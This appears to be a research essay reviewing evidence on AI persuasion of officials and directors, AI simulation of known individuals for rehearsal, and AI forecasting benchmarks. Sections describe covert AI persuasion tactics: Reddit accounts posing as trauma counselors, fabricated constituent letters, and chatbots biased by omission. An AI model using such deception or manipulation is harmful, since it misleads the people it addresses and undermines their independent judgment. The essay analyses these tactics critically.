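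*Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot is more persuasive when it has data that people do not knowingly give. In the study, 24 people wearing virtual-reality headsets spoke with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against their opinions. In half the conversations, the model received the person's heart rate and pupil size. Participants who did not yet know that it received these signals rated its persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had them and 2.33 when it did not. Over the whole study, participants moved toward the model's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the signals and 12 of 46 without.

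The difference is large, but the study was very small, and the signals may not have caused it. When the model received the signals, it was also told to infer the person's state and choose a suitable tone. In the other conversations, it received neither the signals nor those instructions. It also asked fewer questions when it had the signals. A fair test would give the model the same instructions in the comparison conversations, but with another person's heartbeat data.

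### The covert Reddit experiment

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They did not tell the users. For some comments, language models first inferred the user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from old posts. The system wrote sixteen replies to each post, used a model to pick the best in a tournament, and published the winner after a random delay. The forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025, causing an outcry. Reddit banned the accounts, and the draft paper was taken offline.

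The moderators released the comments, and *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) used another language model to classify the tactics in 1,532 of them. The AI accounts disagreed with something the user had said in 93% of comments, though 73% also conceded a point or expressed some agreement. They cited outside sources such as laws or research in 75%, claimed relevant personal experience in 65%, and adopted an identity, such as a profession or a history of trauma, in 43%. Earlier studies of human comments on the forum found authority claims in fewer than half of them and a more even balance of agreement and disagreement.

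The archive does not show which tactics worked. It does not identify the comments that used personal information, and Jaidka and Ahmed did not compare them with human replies to the same posts. The average account posted about 46 comments, and publicly reported totals per account ranged from 6 to 12 "deltas", the forum's award for changing someone's mind. These totals are less impressive than they sound because the users had asked for counterarguments.

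A chief executive cannot pretend to be a trauma counselor in front of the board, but could do something comparable by inventing other people, such as worried shareholders who write to a director or constituents who write to a legislator.

### Experiments on officials

In 2020, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether American state legislators would reply to AI-written letters as often as to human ones. They describe the results in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* (2023). Students wrote letters on six issues, and GPT-3, a much earlier model than today's, wrote more in the same style. Kreps and Kriner emailed 32,398 letters to about 7,200 legislators, and the reply rates for human and AI letters differed by only 2% overall. Some of the AI letters contained mistakes that a current model could avoid, such as one from a single father named "Rebecca Johnson".

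A reply suggests that the office believed a constituent had written, but it does not mean that the legislator changed position or even read the letter. If such letters became common, officials would have good reason to discount their mail and rely more on polls and public meetings, as Kreps and Kriner suggest.

The best evidence on changing officials' positions comes from experiments with human lobbyists. For *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) worked with three lobbyists who had good relationships in two state legislatures. In four experiments between 2016 and 2018, they randomly chose which legislators would get the lobbyist's research on a pending bill, then counted who publicly supported it. The research had no detectable effect on support in any experiment. In the one with face-to-face briefings, on bills to help veterans, the estimated effect on sponsorship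 was −1.2 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.1. This is consistent with a gain of up to about 3 points.

Repeated contact did not help either. Of the legislators a college's lobbyist did not contact in either of two years, 2.4% endorsed the college's budget requests, compared with 3.2% of those contacted in one year and 1.2% of those contacted in both.

These results are a useful corrective to the survey experiments because the lobbyists supplied relevant facts, which also seem to be what makes AI persuasive. But a one-page research sheet differs from a conversation, and three of the experiments relied on email and counted tweets. Camp and colleagues also point out that lobbying may work better while a bill is still being written, or when it targets a few key legislators. An insider group trying to win over one director would likewise be targeting a key individual.

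No published experiment has measured whether AI help changes the vote of a serving director, legislator or judge. *Evaluating an AI Evidence Intermediary to Improve Research Use* (de Silva, 2026), a registered trial, will test whether Sri Lankan officials make more use of research when they have a specialized AI platform. Nobody will try to persuade the officials of anything as part of the trial. It plans to include only 60 of them, enough to detect a large effect but not a modest one, and should finish in January 2028.

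### Persuading the people and machines that brief them

A director or minister usually reads what somebody else has selected and summarized. The person who prepares this material may be easier to persuade than the decision-maker, and has the decision-maker's trust, which the insider group lacks.

In the veterans experiment, a legislative staffer gave some of the legislators the same information as the lobbyist. Support among these legislators was about 10 points higher than in the control group, but the staffer had by chance been assigned more of the popular bills. After adjusting for this, Camp and colleagues estimate a gain of 4.0 points, with a standard error of 3.1, so the result could be luck. An experiment with the same staffer a year earlier found a gain of about 5 points, which makes luck a less likely explanation. Camp and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Christian Grose and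 others in which lobbying legislators' aides raised public support for a budget item by 12 points. The lobbying worked when the lobbyist took the aide to dinner, but not when they met in the capitol building. An AI can help someone prepare for such a dinner, but it is unknown whether better preparation would matter, since the setting may explain most of the effect.

The aide may increasingly be an AI. A director who gives a chatbot 300 pages of board papers and asks for the main arguments depends on how the chatbot weighs them. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) tested this kind of judgment with 15 appeal cases that had divided real judges. Language models wrote arguments for each side, and 20 other models or versions of models decided who should win. Suttle and Lillis then checked how much the decision depended on which model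 had written the argument.

Across a mix of pairings between AI advocates, the better one typically won 58% to 71% of the time, depending on the AI judge. The strongest advocate beat the weakest 63% to over 90% of the time. That pairing was usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, which were released about a year and a half apart. The difference was usually smallest between Claude and Gemini, which were about equally good. This is some of the most direct evidence that a private lead could matter, because both sides had an AI and the difference between the AIs affected the result. It also suggests that a small lead would give little advantage.

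Presenting the two sides in the opposite order changed the judges' decisions in 11% to 58% of cases. In a separate test, Suttle and Lillis gave each judge only an argument against the conclusion it had reached on its own. GPT-5.1 changed its decision in under a fifth of cases, but two versions of DeepSeek's model changed theirs in about three quarters. A director whose assistant reads only management's papers is in a situation closer to this second test. Asking for the other side's case first would be a simple precaution.

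### Supplying the adviser

An AI company may also supply the chatbot that the director or official consults. Marsh (2026), in *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, raises this worry about governments and warns of subtle bias as well as obvious errors.

A supplier that wanted to influence users could make its chatbot argue for a position. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), instructing a model to argue for one side raised the share of people who took that side by 10.6 percentage points more than letting it discuss the topic naturally. The covert chatbot that Velez and colleagues tested had a much smaller effect, but it had to bring up the subject itself, whereas a director who asks for advice on next week's vote has already raised it and wants an answer.

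But open advocacy is easy to notice, so a supplier could instead have the chatbot leave out an option or describe one risk in more detail than another. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* explains that this is hard to detect because a chatbot combines sources into a single account and suggests what to do next, rather than listing the sources as a search engine does, so the user does not see what is missing. None of the persuasion experiments described so far measured how well these methods work on someone making a real decision.

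A director can check a chatbot's advice by asking a rival company's chatbot the same question, but a different answer is only weak evidence of tampering. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026), which examines legislators' use of commercial models, notes that the models' answers can change with the wording of a question and even between identical requests. Suspicion can still make a chatbot less persuasive, even without proof. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), 2,144 people discussed a mistaken economic belief of theirs with ChatGPT, and a short warning that the model was biased against their party reduced its persuasive effect by 28%. A rival or a staff member might weaken a chatbot's influence on a director with a similar warning, whether or not it was true.

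### An experiment that would settle more of this

A direct test would need experienced decision-makers and an opposing side that uses different AI. Researchers could recruit former directors, put them on boards of seven, and give each board two weeks to study a realistic file on a proposal to give up a veto. Former executives would argue for the proposal and receive a bonus if it passed. The directors' pay would depend on how independent experts rated their decision, so they could lose money by giving in.

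On half the boards, chosen at random, everyone would use the same model. On the other half the executives would have a newer one. The value of the private lead would be

share voting yes when only the executives have the newer model − share voting yes when both sides have the same model.

No company would have to lend an unreleased system for this, because giving the directors last year's public model would create a similar gap. The difficulty is recruiting enough directors. If votes were independent, the researchers would need about 400 in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share voting yes. But members of a board influence each other, so each additional vote is less informative. With a correlation of 0.2 between votes on the same board, each half would need 2.2 times as many directors (1 + 6 × 0.2), or about 880 on 126 boards.

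A cheaper version would repeat the veterans experiment with a lobbyist who uses a leading model to prepare for some meetings but not others. The legislators and bills would be real, and bill sponsorship is public record.

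## Can AI simulate a known person well enough to rehearse on?

Before talking to a real director, the chief executive could practice on a simulated person, a language model instructed or trained to answer as a particular real person would. Staff would collect the director's speeches, votes and messages, give them to a model, and tell it to respond as the director. They would then try a hundred ways of making the case to the model, and the director would hear only the one that worked best.

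Some organizations already use AI versions of real people for rehearsal or study. Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, told a podcast that staff had built a "Dara AI" and practiced presentations on it before giving them to him, NDTV reports. The Star's *CIA’s chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025) reports that CIA analysts can talk to virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers.

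A rehearsal could bring out objections the director is likely to raise, so the executives can prepare answers. It could also show which approach would work best, but this is much harder because the simulation has to rank the approaches as the director would.

### How closely a simulation matches one person

The best-known test is by Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. An AI interviewer talked to each of 1,052 Americans for about two hours about their lives and views. The researchers gave each transcript to a language model, which then answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, as that person. It picked the person's actual answer 68.85% of the time. The people themselves, asked again two weeks later, repeated only 81.25% of their answers. Since no simulation can be expected to predict people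 better than they predict themselves, the researchers divided one figure by the other:

68.85 ÷ 81.25 = 0.85.

This "normalized accuracy" of 85% sounds better than it is, because many survey questions have one answer that most people give. In a late 2026 revision that used Claude Opus 5.5, always guessing the most common answer was right 59.3% of the time, and people repeated 79.5% of their own answers, so guessing this way has a normalized accuracy of 75%. A simulation given only demographic facts was right 60.4% of the time. One given both the interview and the person's other survey answers was right 72.8% of the time, which closed about two thirds of the gap between guessing the most common answer and people's own consistency.

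The same data did not help predict what people would do with money. Participants played five economic games in which they decided whether to share, trust or cooperate for real payments. No simulation built by instructing a model predicted their choices better than assuming that everyone made the average choice.

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports a harder test, which used simulations, or "digital twins", of people who had already answered more than 500 questions and compared the twins' answers with the people's own in 19 new studies. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the twins scored 0.748. The same model with no information about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. The correlation between the twins' and people's answers averaged 0.20, so the twins were poor at predicting who would give higher or lower answers than others.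 GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better.

One likely reason for the difference is how closely the questions matched the information the model had. Park and colleagues estimate that participants directly answered about one in ten survey questions in their interviews, and that the answers to about four in ten could be inferred from what they said. The Columbia University researchers asked about subjects such as hiring algorithms and luxury goods, which the earlier questions mostly did not cover. It would be relatively easy to simulate a director's views on the board's veto if the director has often written about it, but simulating their response to a proposal unlike anything they have discussed would be closer to the Columbia test.

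### Predicting a group without predicting its members

A simulation of the board could correctly forecast four votes in favor but be wrong about which four directors would cast them, because errors in opposite directions cancel out in the total. The forecast would be accurate enough for a poll, but a chief executive who relied on it would approach the wrong directors.

Results for groups are therefore better. In *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation* (2026), simulated audiences picked the better-performing version in 75% to 80% of 40 tests in which a company had shown different versions of something to different customers. The system in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) got the direction of differences between groups right 84% of the time, compared with 81% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 77% for a statistical model that used only demographic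 facts. However, predictions for individuals and for the group do not always improve together. In one case in *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* (2026), extra personal data brought the predicted group closer to the real one but made the predictions for individuals worse.

Averaging does not cancel errors that all the simulated people share. The Columbia twins' group averages were off by 0.35 standard deviations, making them about as informative as a survey of ten people. The worst shared error for rehearsal is that simulated people are too easily swayed. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) cites studies in which simulated customers showed half the resistance of real people who had decided not to buy, and simulated readers overreacted to rewritten headlines. Even Park and colleagues' best simulations exaggerated the effects of five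 psychology experiments by a median factor of 4.9. They ranked larger effects above smaller ones, with a correlation of 0.92, but five experiments are too few to rely on.

### Simulated courts, committees and boards

Supreme Court justices are good subjects for simulation because they explain their votes at length. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) had models summarize justices' past opinions on 14 points, such as whether they hold that law rests on moral principle. They then gave models this profile, without the justice's name, and asked which side the justice took in 110 divided cases. The models were right 62% of the time on average and 71% at best, compared with 50% for random guessing.

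The models were correct for 83% of the justices who wrote for the majority but only 41% of those who wrote the dissent. Without a profile, they sided with the majority in 91% of cases, perhaps because they rated its reasoning as stronger or their training data included the outcome. The profile only partly corrected this. A model that favors management's case might overestimate a doubtful director's support in the same way. A real rehearsal should be somewhat more accurate than this test, because an executive would know the director's name and have the full record.

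*DRAssist* (2025) describes a much older method that needs no language model. Roger Guimerà and Marta Sales-Pardo predicted 83% of individual justices' votes from the other eight votes in the case and the court's voting history, without reading the case. A chief executive who already knows how three directors will vote has some of the same kind of information for predicting the other directors' votes.

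The most accurate simulation of an institution models the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates. In *FOMC In Silico*, Kazinnik and Sinclair (2026) gave simulated committee members their real counterparts' biographies and recent speeches, along with the economic data of the time, and had them debate and vote. The simulation correctly predicted 91% of the committee's decisions to raise, cut or hold rates across 218 meetings since 2000, compared with 66% for always predicting no change.

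The model could recall 97% of the real decisions when asked directly, so it might have been recalling them rather than predicting them. Against this, the average error in the predicted rate was about the same for the 22 meetings after the model's training data ended, but the model got the direction right only 78% of the time over the 23 most recent meetings, nearly all of which came after that date. Combining the members' initial opinions with a voting formula predicted rates as well as the simulated debate did. Kazinnik and Sinclair also set the threshold for dissent so that the frequency of dissent matched history, so the match is not evidence that the simulation can predict who will dissent.

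They then used the simulated committee to study political pressure. When a president secretly told the chair what rate to propose, the other members outvoted the chair. When the president made the demand publicly, the members moved about a tenth of the way toward it. An insider group would want this kind of prediction about its own board. But a simulation that accurately predicts how a committee responds to inflation and unemployment may still be wrong about how its members respond to pressure.

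A practice hearing, or moot court, tests whether rehearsal can serve the more modest purpose of finding objections. In *AI-Assisted Moot Courts*, Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) used models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro to simulate the justices' questions in 62 cases argued in 2024. With repeated runs, five of eight simulators touched on more than 60% of the legal issues raised in the real hearings, which would be useful preparation, though the best fully covered only 41%.

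The simulated justices were much worse at reacting to a bad performance. When an advocate abruptly conceded and began arguing for the other side, they objected less than 10% of the time. Yet human evaluators found several simulators' questions more realistic than the real justices' questions. This is a reason to give little weight to *Simulating The U.S. Senate* (2024), which had experts rate how believable a simulated Intelligence Committee was, since a believable simulation can still be wrong about how its members would vote.

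Company boards are harder for outsiders to study because they rarely publish individual directors' votes. *Using Large Language Models to Construct Virtual Top Managers* (2026) proposes a way to simulate executives for research. A company could test a simulated director against its own minutes, but most boards have few divided votes to test on. If the simulation predicted 16 of 20 votes correctly, its true accuracy could plausibly be between 56% and 94%. Simulated leaders in war games are even harder to test, because the crisis usually never happens and nobody learns what the real leader would have done.

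### What a rehearsal is worth

Most of these tests measure whether AI can predict a person's opinions or vote, but rehearsal requires predicting which of several messages will work best on that person. The closest test is *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness* (2026), which used simulations of individual people to predict how those people would rate messages about quitting smoking, though not whether the messages would change their minds. The best versions predicted the direction of the rating correctly 66% to 75% of the time, and the exact rating on a five-point scale a little under half the time.

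Suppose one approach to a doubtful director has a 15% chance of success and another has a 5% chance, and the executives cannot tell which is which. If they choose at random, their chance is 10%. If a simulation ranks the two correctly with probability *a*, their chance rises by

(*a* − ½) × (15 − 5) percentage points.

The chief executive needs to persuade only one of the four doubters. If the same numbers apply to each doubter and they decide independently, the chance of winning the vote rises as follows.

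| How often the simulation ranks the approaches correctly | Chance of winning over one director | Chance of winning at least one of four |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 34% |
| 60% | 11% | 37% |
| 80% | 13% | 43% |
| 100% | 15% | 48% |

Compared with choosing an approach at random, a simulation that ranks the approaches correctly 80% of the time adds 9 points to the chance of winning the vote, which most executives would gladly take. One that is right 60% of the time is hardly worth the trouble. Executives would not choose at random, though, and a chief executive who has known the directors for years might pick the better approach 70% of the time, for a 40% chance of winning. That executive would do worse by deferring to the 60% simulation. The advantage of a private model over a public one is smaller still. If the public model ranked the approaches correctly 75% of the time and the private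 one 80%, the difference would be half a point per director.

Trying a hundred approaches instead of two seems to offer much more, but it also gives the simulation's errors a hundred chances to look like successes. Suppose the approaches' true effects on the director's attitude vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the simulation's errors are independent of them with a standard deviation of 4. Such a simulation would rank a random pair correctly about 65% of the time. The best of a hundred would on average look 11.2 points better than a typical approach. The expected real share of that advantage is

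2² ÷ (2² + 4²) = 1/5,

so it would actually be about 2.2 points better. With a thousand tries the winner would look 14.5 points better and be 2.9 points better. Searching longer still helps a little here, but mostly it makes the executives overconfident.

Rehearsal can also do harm if the simulation has a weakness, such as giving in to flattery. A search for the best approach would then tend to favor flattery, which the real director might resent. *LOGIGEN* (2026) reports a similar problem in training AI agents. An agent trained with a very predictable simulated user scored higher during training but performed worse afterward, while one trained with a more varied simulated user held up. Using several simulations should therefore help, but *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) warns that agreement among simulators cannot replace a check on real people, and models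 from different companies may share the same biases.

Choosing the best of many attempts can work on real people, as it did for the small model in the *Science* study by Hackenburg and colleagues. But the model that picked the small model's replies had learned what persuades people in general from tens of thousands of real conversations, and nobody has thousands of recorded attempts to persuade one director.

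### Long records and short ones

Public figures leave far more material for a simulation than most people do. George Washington University's *Faux Fed, Real Stakes* describes simulated rate-setters that draw on speeches, voting records, biographies and communication styles. A newly elected legislator has no voting record to learn from. *Political Actor Agent* (2024) tries to get around this problem by having language models play the legislators.

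The amount of text may matter less than its subject. When Park and colleagues randomly deleted 80% of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. A private person who has written ten frank emails about a merger may be easier to simulate on that merger than a senator with a thousand speeches on other subjects. Speeches also leave out what people prefer not to say in public. The Columbia digital twins were less accurate on political questions and on questions where one answer was more socially acceptable. They were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, a group that includes most directors.

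Using a better model seems to improve simulations surprisingly little. Simulations based on interviews alone were right 68.85% of the time in 2024 and 69.4% with Claude Opus 5.5 two years later, although small changes in the test make the comparison rough. Gemini 3.7 Flash, from Google's cheaper line, was the most accurate model in the test on Supreme Court justices. Park and colleagues also trained an open-weight model on participants' answers, which distorted the group's opinions less than the leading model did. If this pattern holds, the executives' advantage in a rehearsal would come mainly from the years of private correspondence in the company's files. A director could also simulate the chief executive with a public model, but would have only their own half of the correspondence.

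## How well does AI forecast political and business events?

Simulating a director involves predicting one person, but executives also want to forecast events that depend on many people, such as whether a bill will pass, a regulator will sue or a rival will go public. Researchers can test this kind of forecasting relatively easily by asking people and AI systems questions before anyone knows the answers, then checking their responses against what happens.

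### Scoring a forecast

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. But calibration alone is not very useful. Suppose a legislature votes on ten bills and passes six. One forecaster gives every bill a 60% chance. Another gives five bills an 80% chance and the other five a 40% chance, and four of the first group and two of the second pass. Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, but only the second can tell which bills are more likely to pass.

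The Brier score, on which lower is better, picks up the difference. The forecaster who always says 60% scores

(6 × 0.4² + 4 × 0.6²) ÷ 10 = 0.24,

and the one who distinguishes between bills scores

(4 × 0.2² + 1 × 0.8² + 2 × 0.6² + 3 × 0.4²) ÷ 10 = 0.20.

Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25. Useful skill can therefore look like a small difference in the score.

ForecastBench, the main public comparison of AI with superforecasters, now converts Brier scores to an index on which higher is better:

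index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score).

Always saying 50% earns 50, and a perfect forecaster earns 100. The two forecasters in the example would get 51 and 55.

### ForecastBench and the claim of parity

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench. The institute's president is Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research made superforecasters known. Each round has 500 questions. Half are "dataset questions", which software generates from regularly updated records of things such as armed conflicts, economic indicators and share prices. The other half are "market questions", which come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, where people bet on events or estimate their probability. One example was whether Ukraine would hold a presidential election before a ceasefire with Russia. For market questions, forecasters see the market's probability, or price, from ten days before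 their forecasts are due.

The human results come from July 2024, when 39 superforecasters answered one set of questions. ForecastBench uses the median of their forecasts on each question. Current AI systems answer different questions, so the institute adjusts every score for difficulty. On market questions, it measures difficulty by the market's squared error, so a forecaster who only matches the market gets the same credit whether the questions are hard or easy.

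The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that superforecasters still led AI by 0.017 Brier points, and the institute expected AI to catch up around November 2026. In July, it announced that AI had likely reached parity. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, as were entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. According to the institute, if Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the observed one about 41% of the time. For the xAI and Google DeepMind entries, the figure was 14% to 16%. These figures do not rule out a real difference that the test could not detect.

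Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI had done before. The institute considers market questions a better test of human-like judgment because many concern one-off events, while dataset questions favor forecasters who look up a lot of data. On dataset questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on a provisional leaderboard, and the top three came from a company called Torchcast.

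*AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) gives scores from a few months later. Superforecasters scored 68.9 on the index, the best AI systems 68.8, ordinary people 62.8, and language models without special preparation a little over 61. A forecaster would also score 68.9 by giving a 68.9% chance to every event that happened and a 31.1% chance to every event that did not. Harford points out that even the best forecasters are closer to guessing than to omniscience.

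In its announcement, the institute cautioned that the comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation from 2024 that becomes less reliable over time, and that the rankings could change as more questions resolve. It also said that the margins of error overlap so much that the results fit parity better than an AI lead, and warned against treating the superforecasters' score as a ceiling.

### How a forecasting scaffold works

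The leading systems are not plain chatbots. Each has a scaffold, which is software around a model that gives it search, tools and a fixed working procedure. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, describe one in detail, built at the hedge fund Bridgewater. It works as follows:

1. Several copies of a model receive the same question and research it separately. Each decides what to search for in the news, reads the results and uses them to choose its next search.
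2. Each copy writes out its reasoning and gives a probability.
3. A supervising model reads the explanations, looks for points on which they disagree, and runs further searches to settle them. It might check a fact or look up how often similar events have happened.
4. The supervisor produces one probability, and a formula then moves it away from 50%.

Step 1 uses several copies because any one copy may miss an important article or start from the wrong historical comparison. A simple average of many copies' forecasts already does well. When Alur and colleagues asked a model to read all the forecasts and judge between them, it did worse than the average because it gave too much weight to outliers. Telling the model to research the disagreements worked better.

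The formula in step 4 corrects for language models' tendency to give probabilities too close to 50%. A model may give 60% when the evidence supports 85%. A formula that squares the odds, for example, would turn 60% (odds of 3 to 2) into 69% (9 to 4), and 80% (4 to 1) into 94% (16 to 1).

Cassi's system has a similar design. It breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, discards what is old or irrelevant, and collects forecasts from several models. Another model examines their reasoning and gives the final answer.

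In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander describes asking a system from the company FutureSearch whether Americans would catch half as many respiratory infections by 2040. The system took five minutes, cost $8 and produced an estimate of 7%, citing 212 sources. The estimate from a rival system, made by the company Preseen, was 8.8%, and a human superforecaster's was 5% to 10%. The estimates are similar, but they could all be wrong. Alexander notes that a human team would need weeks and could charge tens of thousands of dollars. At $8 a question, the chief executive in the board example could ask about every director, investor and regulator each morning.

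### Were the superforecasters at their best?

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, disputes the claim that AI has matched superforecasters. Its *Not So Fast* objects that AI systems keep improving but are still compared with one set of human forecasts from 2024. The superforecasters had little chance to update their answers and worked largely alone, although research has found that teams of forecasters do better than individuals. The company's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* adds that they had to answer many questions in a short time. About eight people answered each question, compared with at least 16 on a typical job for a client. AI developers also now know what kinds of dataset questions to expect, which the superforecasters did not.

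Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but these objections to a comparison with the best human forecasting are reasonable. It also has reason to distrust provisional results. Four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on the provisional leaderboard in March 2026, but three of them had dropped below by mid-April as more questions resolved.

### How much comes from the market price?

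A forecaster can do fairly well on market questions by copying the price. The institute found that forecasts by GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices the model had seen. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) used ForecastBench's public data to compare 527 forecasters with the market, and 442 did significantly worse. With that many tests, a few forecasters will look good by luck, and after Dominus allowed for this, none did reliably better than the market. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

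This test was harder than Dominus suggests. Dominus describes a comparison with the price the forecasters were shown, but the test used ForecastBench's adjusted scores, which are based on the price on the day the forecasts were due. That price was ten days newer and somewhat more accurate. The institute told Dominus that the newer price is the right standard for systems that have tools. About a quarter of the 273 leaderboard entries scored better than copying the older price would have, before any allowance for luck. Cassi's system beat that copying score by 5.7 index points, and the superforecasters beat it by 4.7.

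Dominus also reports that ForecastBench's own basic models scored 51.5 without the price, barely better than always forecasting 50%. When given the price for the same questions, they scored 68.1, still below the 70.9 they would have earned by copying it exactly.

This matters for an insider group because when an executive asks how seven directors will vote, the AI has no market price to use in its forecast. The basic models in that test lacked the tools and scaffolds of the leading systems, and a system that can read the company's files should do much better. But a high score on ForecastBench's market questions is weak evidence that it will.

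Researchers disagree about whether AI adds anything to a market price. Vaticinus Research (2026), in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, examined 25 rounds of ForecastBench and found that leading models added almost nothing, while superforecasters added at least ten times as much in the one round they entered. Alur and colleagues tested their system on 1,610 harder questions from a busy prediction market. The system was slightly less accurate than the market, but combining the two was more accurate than the market alone. The results may differ because the system's scaffold has the models search for information that the price might not reflect.

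A *Financial Times* test in July 2026 also found that AI could match a market without beating it. The test compared an AI system with the market on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. According to Good Judgment, the system relied heavily on market indicators by its own description. Good Judgment says its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. Before the September 2025 rate cut, they put its probability at 100%, while the market's estimate was in the low 90s and the AI's was for a time below 90%. This one success is weak evidence that they forecast better, because an event with a 92% probability usually happens too.

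### Professionals against AI on Metaculus

The forecasting website Metaculus runs a contest that avoids several of Good Judgment's objections. Ten professionals with excellent records on the site answer the same new questions as the AI systems. In the spring 2026 season, the professionals had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The AI systems could not see the professionals' answers. Questions included how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter, whether OpenAI would file to go public by mid-March, and whether the American government would have designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk by May.

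Metaculus combines the professionals' forecasts into one team forecast and does the same for ten AI systems, which it selects by their results on other questions. For a yes-or-no question, it compares the probabilities the two teams gave to what actually happened:

score = 100 × ln(AI team's probability ÷ professionals' probability).

If the professionals gave the actual outcome an 80% chance and the AI team gave it 70%, the AI team scores −13.4. A score of zero means they did equally well.

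| Season | AI team's average score | Clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on December 1, gives the latest score as −0.26, which means that the AI team typically gave the actual outcome about a quarter of one percent less probability than the professionals did. A score of −20 means about 18% less. The professionals have still never lost a season, but their lead is now far too small to distinguish from luck. In spring, when the teams shared 99 questions, the margin of error ran from −4.9 to 2.4.

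This is better evidence of parity than ForecastBench provides, because the people worked at the same time as the AI and could learn from one another. But the parity is between teams. The best single AI system scored −4.5 against the professionals' team in spring, when nine of the ten professionals individually beat every AI system. By summer, only four of the ten did. Adding more AI systems to a team eventually stops helping. Wilson reports that a team of all 274 AI entrants scored −12.1 in summer, much worse than the best ten.

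Professional-level forecasting of public events was not limited to AI companies. In the spring contest, hobbyists built seven of the ten best AI systems. Leaving out Metaculus's own entries, the ten highest-placed developers who answered a survey all used GPT-5.2 or a later GPT-5 model, which anyone could pay to use. To gain an advantage from forecasting, an insider group would need a model that performs well above professional level, or information that outsiders lack.

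The underlying model matters. Metaculus ran eight pairs of entries that differed only in how much reasoning the model did before answering, and the entry that reasoned more won every time. But the scaffold has become more important. A model with one standard set of instructions and a news search came second of 96 entrants in the second quarter of 2025, while the best such entry came 18th of 173 in spring 2026.

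In July 2026, Alexander tried to put people and AI on one approximate scale, on which the older model GPT-4o scores zero. He estimated that the best AI systems score about 31 points and top professionals about 36. He got the AI figure by extending the trend for ordinary models and adding nine months of progress for a good scaffold. Several people in the field told him that this underestimated the scaffolds. Team results published since then show AI and people closer than the five-point gap suggests, although they use a different score.

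People and AI systems also compete in the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament with about 50 questions a season, such as who would win Nepal's elections. Humans took the first two places in spring 2026, and Preseen's system came third. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports that on August 20 an AI system led the summer tournament and other AI systems held four more of the top ten places. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, calls such results closer to exhibition matches than to strict tests. The fall tournament runs until January 1, 2027 (Metaculus, 2026). The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026, and Harford wrote in October that it was still collecting human forecasts. Until the institute publishes the results, the ForecastBench comparison depends on the answers from 2024.

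By November, Alexander considered it settled that specialized AI systems equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions (*The AI Forecasting Agenda*, 2026). He estimated that standard models such as ChatGPT and Claude were about six months behind those systems.

### Long horizons and badly chosen questions

An ordinary question here means one with a clear answer that arrives soon. ForecastBench includes questions about events up to ten years away, but most of those that have resolved are short-term, and Metaculus's contests last a few months. A company deciding whether to fight a law or live with it may care about the next decade. Alexander asked two AI systems how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty slowing AI, with technical checks on data centers. They answered 1% and 2.2%. He set these figures aside because he considered the question outside what such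 systems are good at, but he admitted that he had rejected their advice the first time it challenged his views.

AI progress itself has been unusually hard to predict. According to Alexander, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In summer 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous questions in mathematics, within the year, and it did. People inside an AI company may be able to predict AI progress better than outsiders even without a better forecasting model, because they can see what their unreleased systems do.

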